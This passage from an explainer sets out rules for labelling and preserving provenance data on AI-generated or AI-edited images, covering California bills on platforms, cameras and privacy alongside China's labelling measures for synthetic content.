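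The law also exempts "minor modifications" by AI, such as cropping, sharpening and changes to brightness or colour. This keeps labels off many harmless edits, but the exemption does not depend on whether an edit changes the picture's meaning. Cropping out the dry pavement next to a puddle would be exempt, while using AI to remove a raindrop would require disclosure.

Platforms' duties begin on 1 January 2027. Assembly Bill 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) covers social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for provenance data in a standard format, tell users whether it identifies an image as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and name the AI system or device. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip the data from uploaded or downloaded files.

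Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download. A downloaded record must be in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, which should make it harder to reuse a genuine history for a fake picture.

These inspection and preservation duties cover "system provenance data", which can't reasonably be linked to a particular user, so platforms don't have to keep or display personal information. This protects users' privacy but is hard to reconcile with C2PA's ban on redacting the list of actions. A platform that found a name in that list might have to either expose it or drop the whole manifest.

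The ban on stripping records also doesn't require platforms to keep them valid. A platform could resize a photograph and leave the old manifest attached, and a checking tool would then report a mismatch. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms consider adding a new manifest when they change a file, but the bill doesn't require this.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028 to embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time in the content they capture by default. The requirement applies only where it is technically feasible and consistent with established standards. The bill describes the disclosure as an option for the user, so a photographer in danger should be able to turn it off.

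Senate Bill 1000 bars the free checking tools from displaying personal information unless the person it concerns expressly consents. The ban covers only those tools, and anyone who has a file with a readable manifest can open the manifest in other software. Companies must also warn users that personal information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

#### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The provider of an image generator has to add a visible label to a picture like the flooded street and a tag to the file's metadata. The tag identifies the picture as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a content number. It also has fields for the platform that distributes the picture, but no list of edits.

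Platforms must check for the tag and display a prominent notice if they find one. If there is no tag but the uploader declares AI use, the notice describes the picture as possibly AI-generated. If the platform detects signs of AI without a tag or declaration, the notice describes the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. These distinctions give viewers some indication of how strong the evidence is, which a plain "AI" label doesn't provide.

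A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first explain the user's labelling responsibilities, then keep a log for at least six months of who received the copy. The hidden tag stays in the file, and the authorities can use the log to trace the person who asked for the copy. Other viewers see no label unless a platform or the user adds one.
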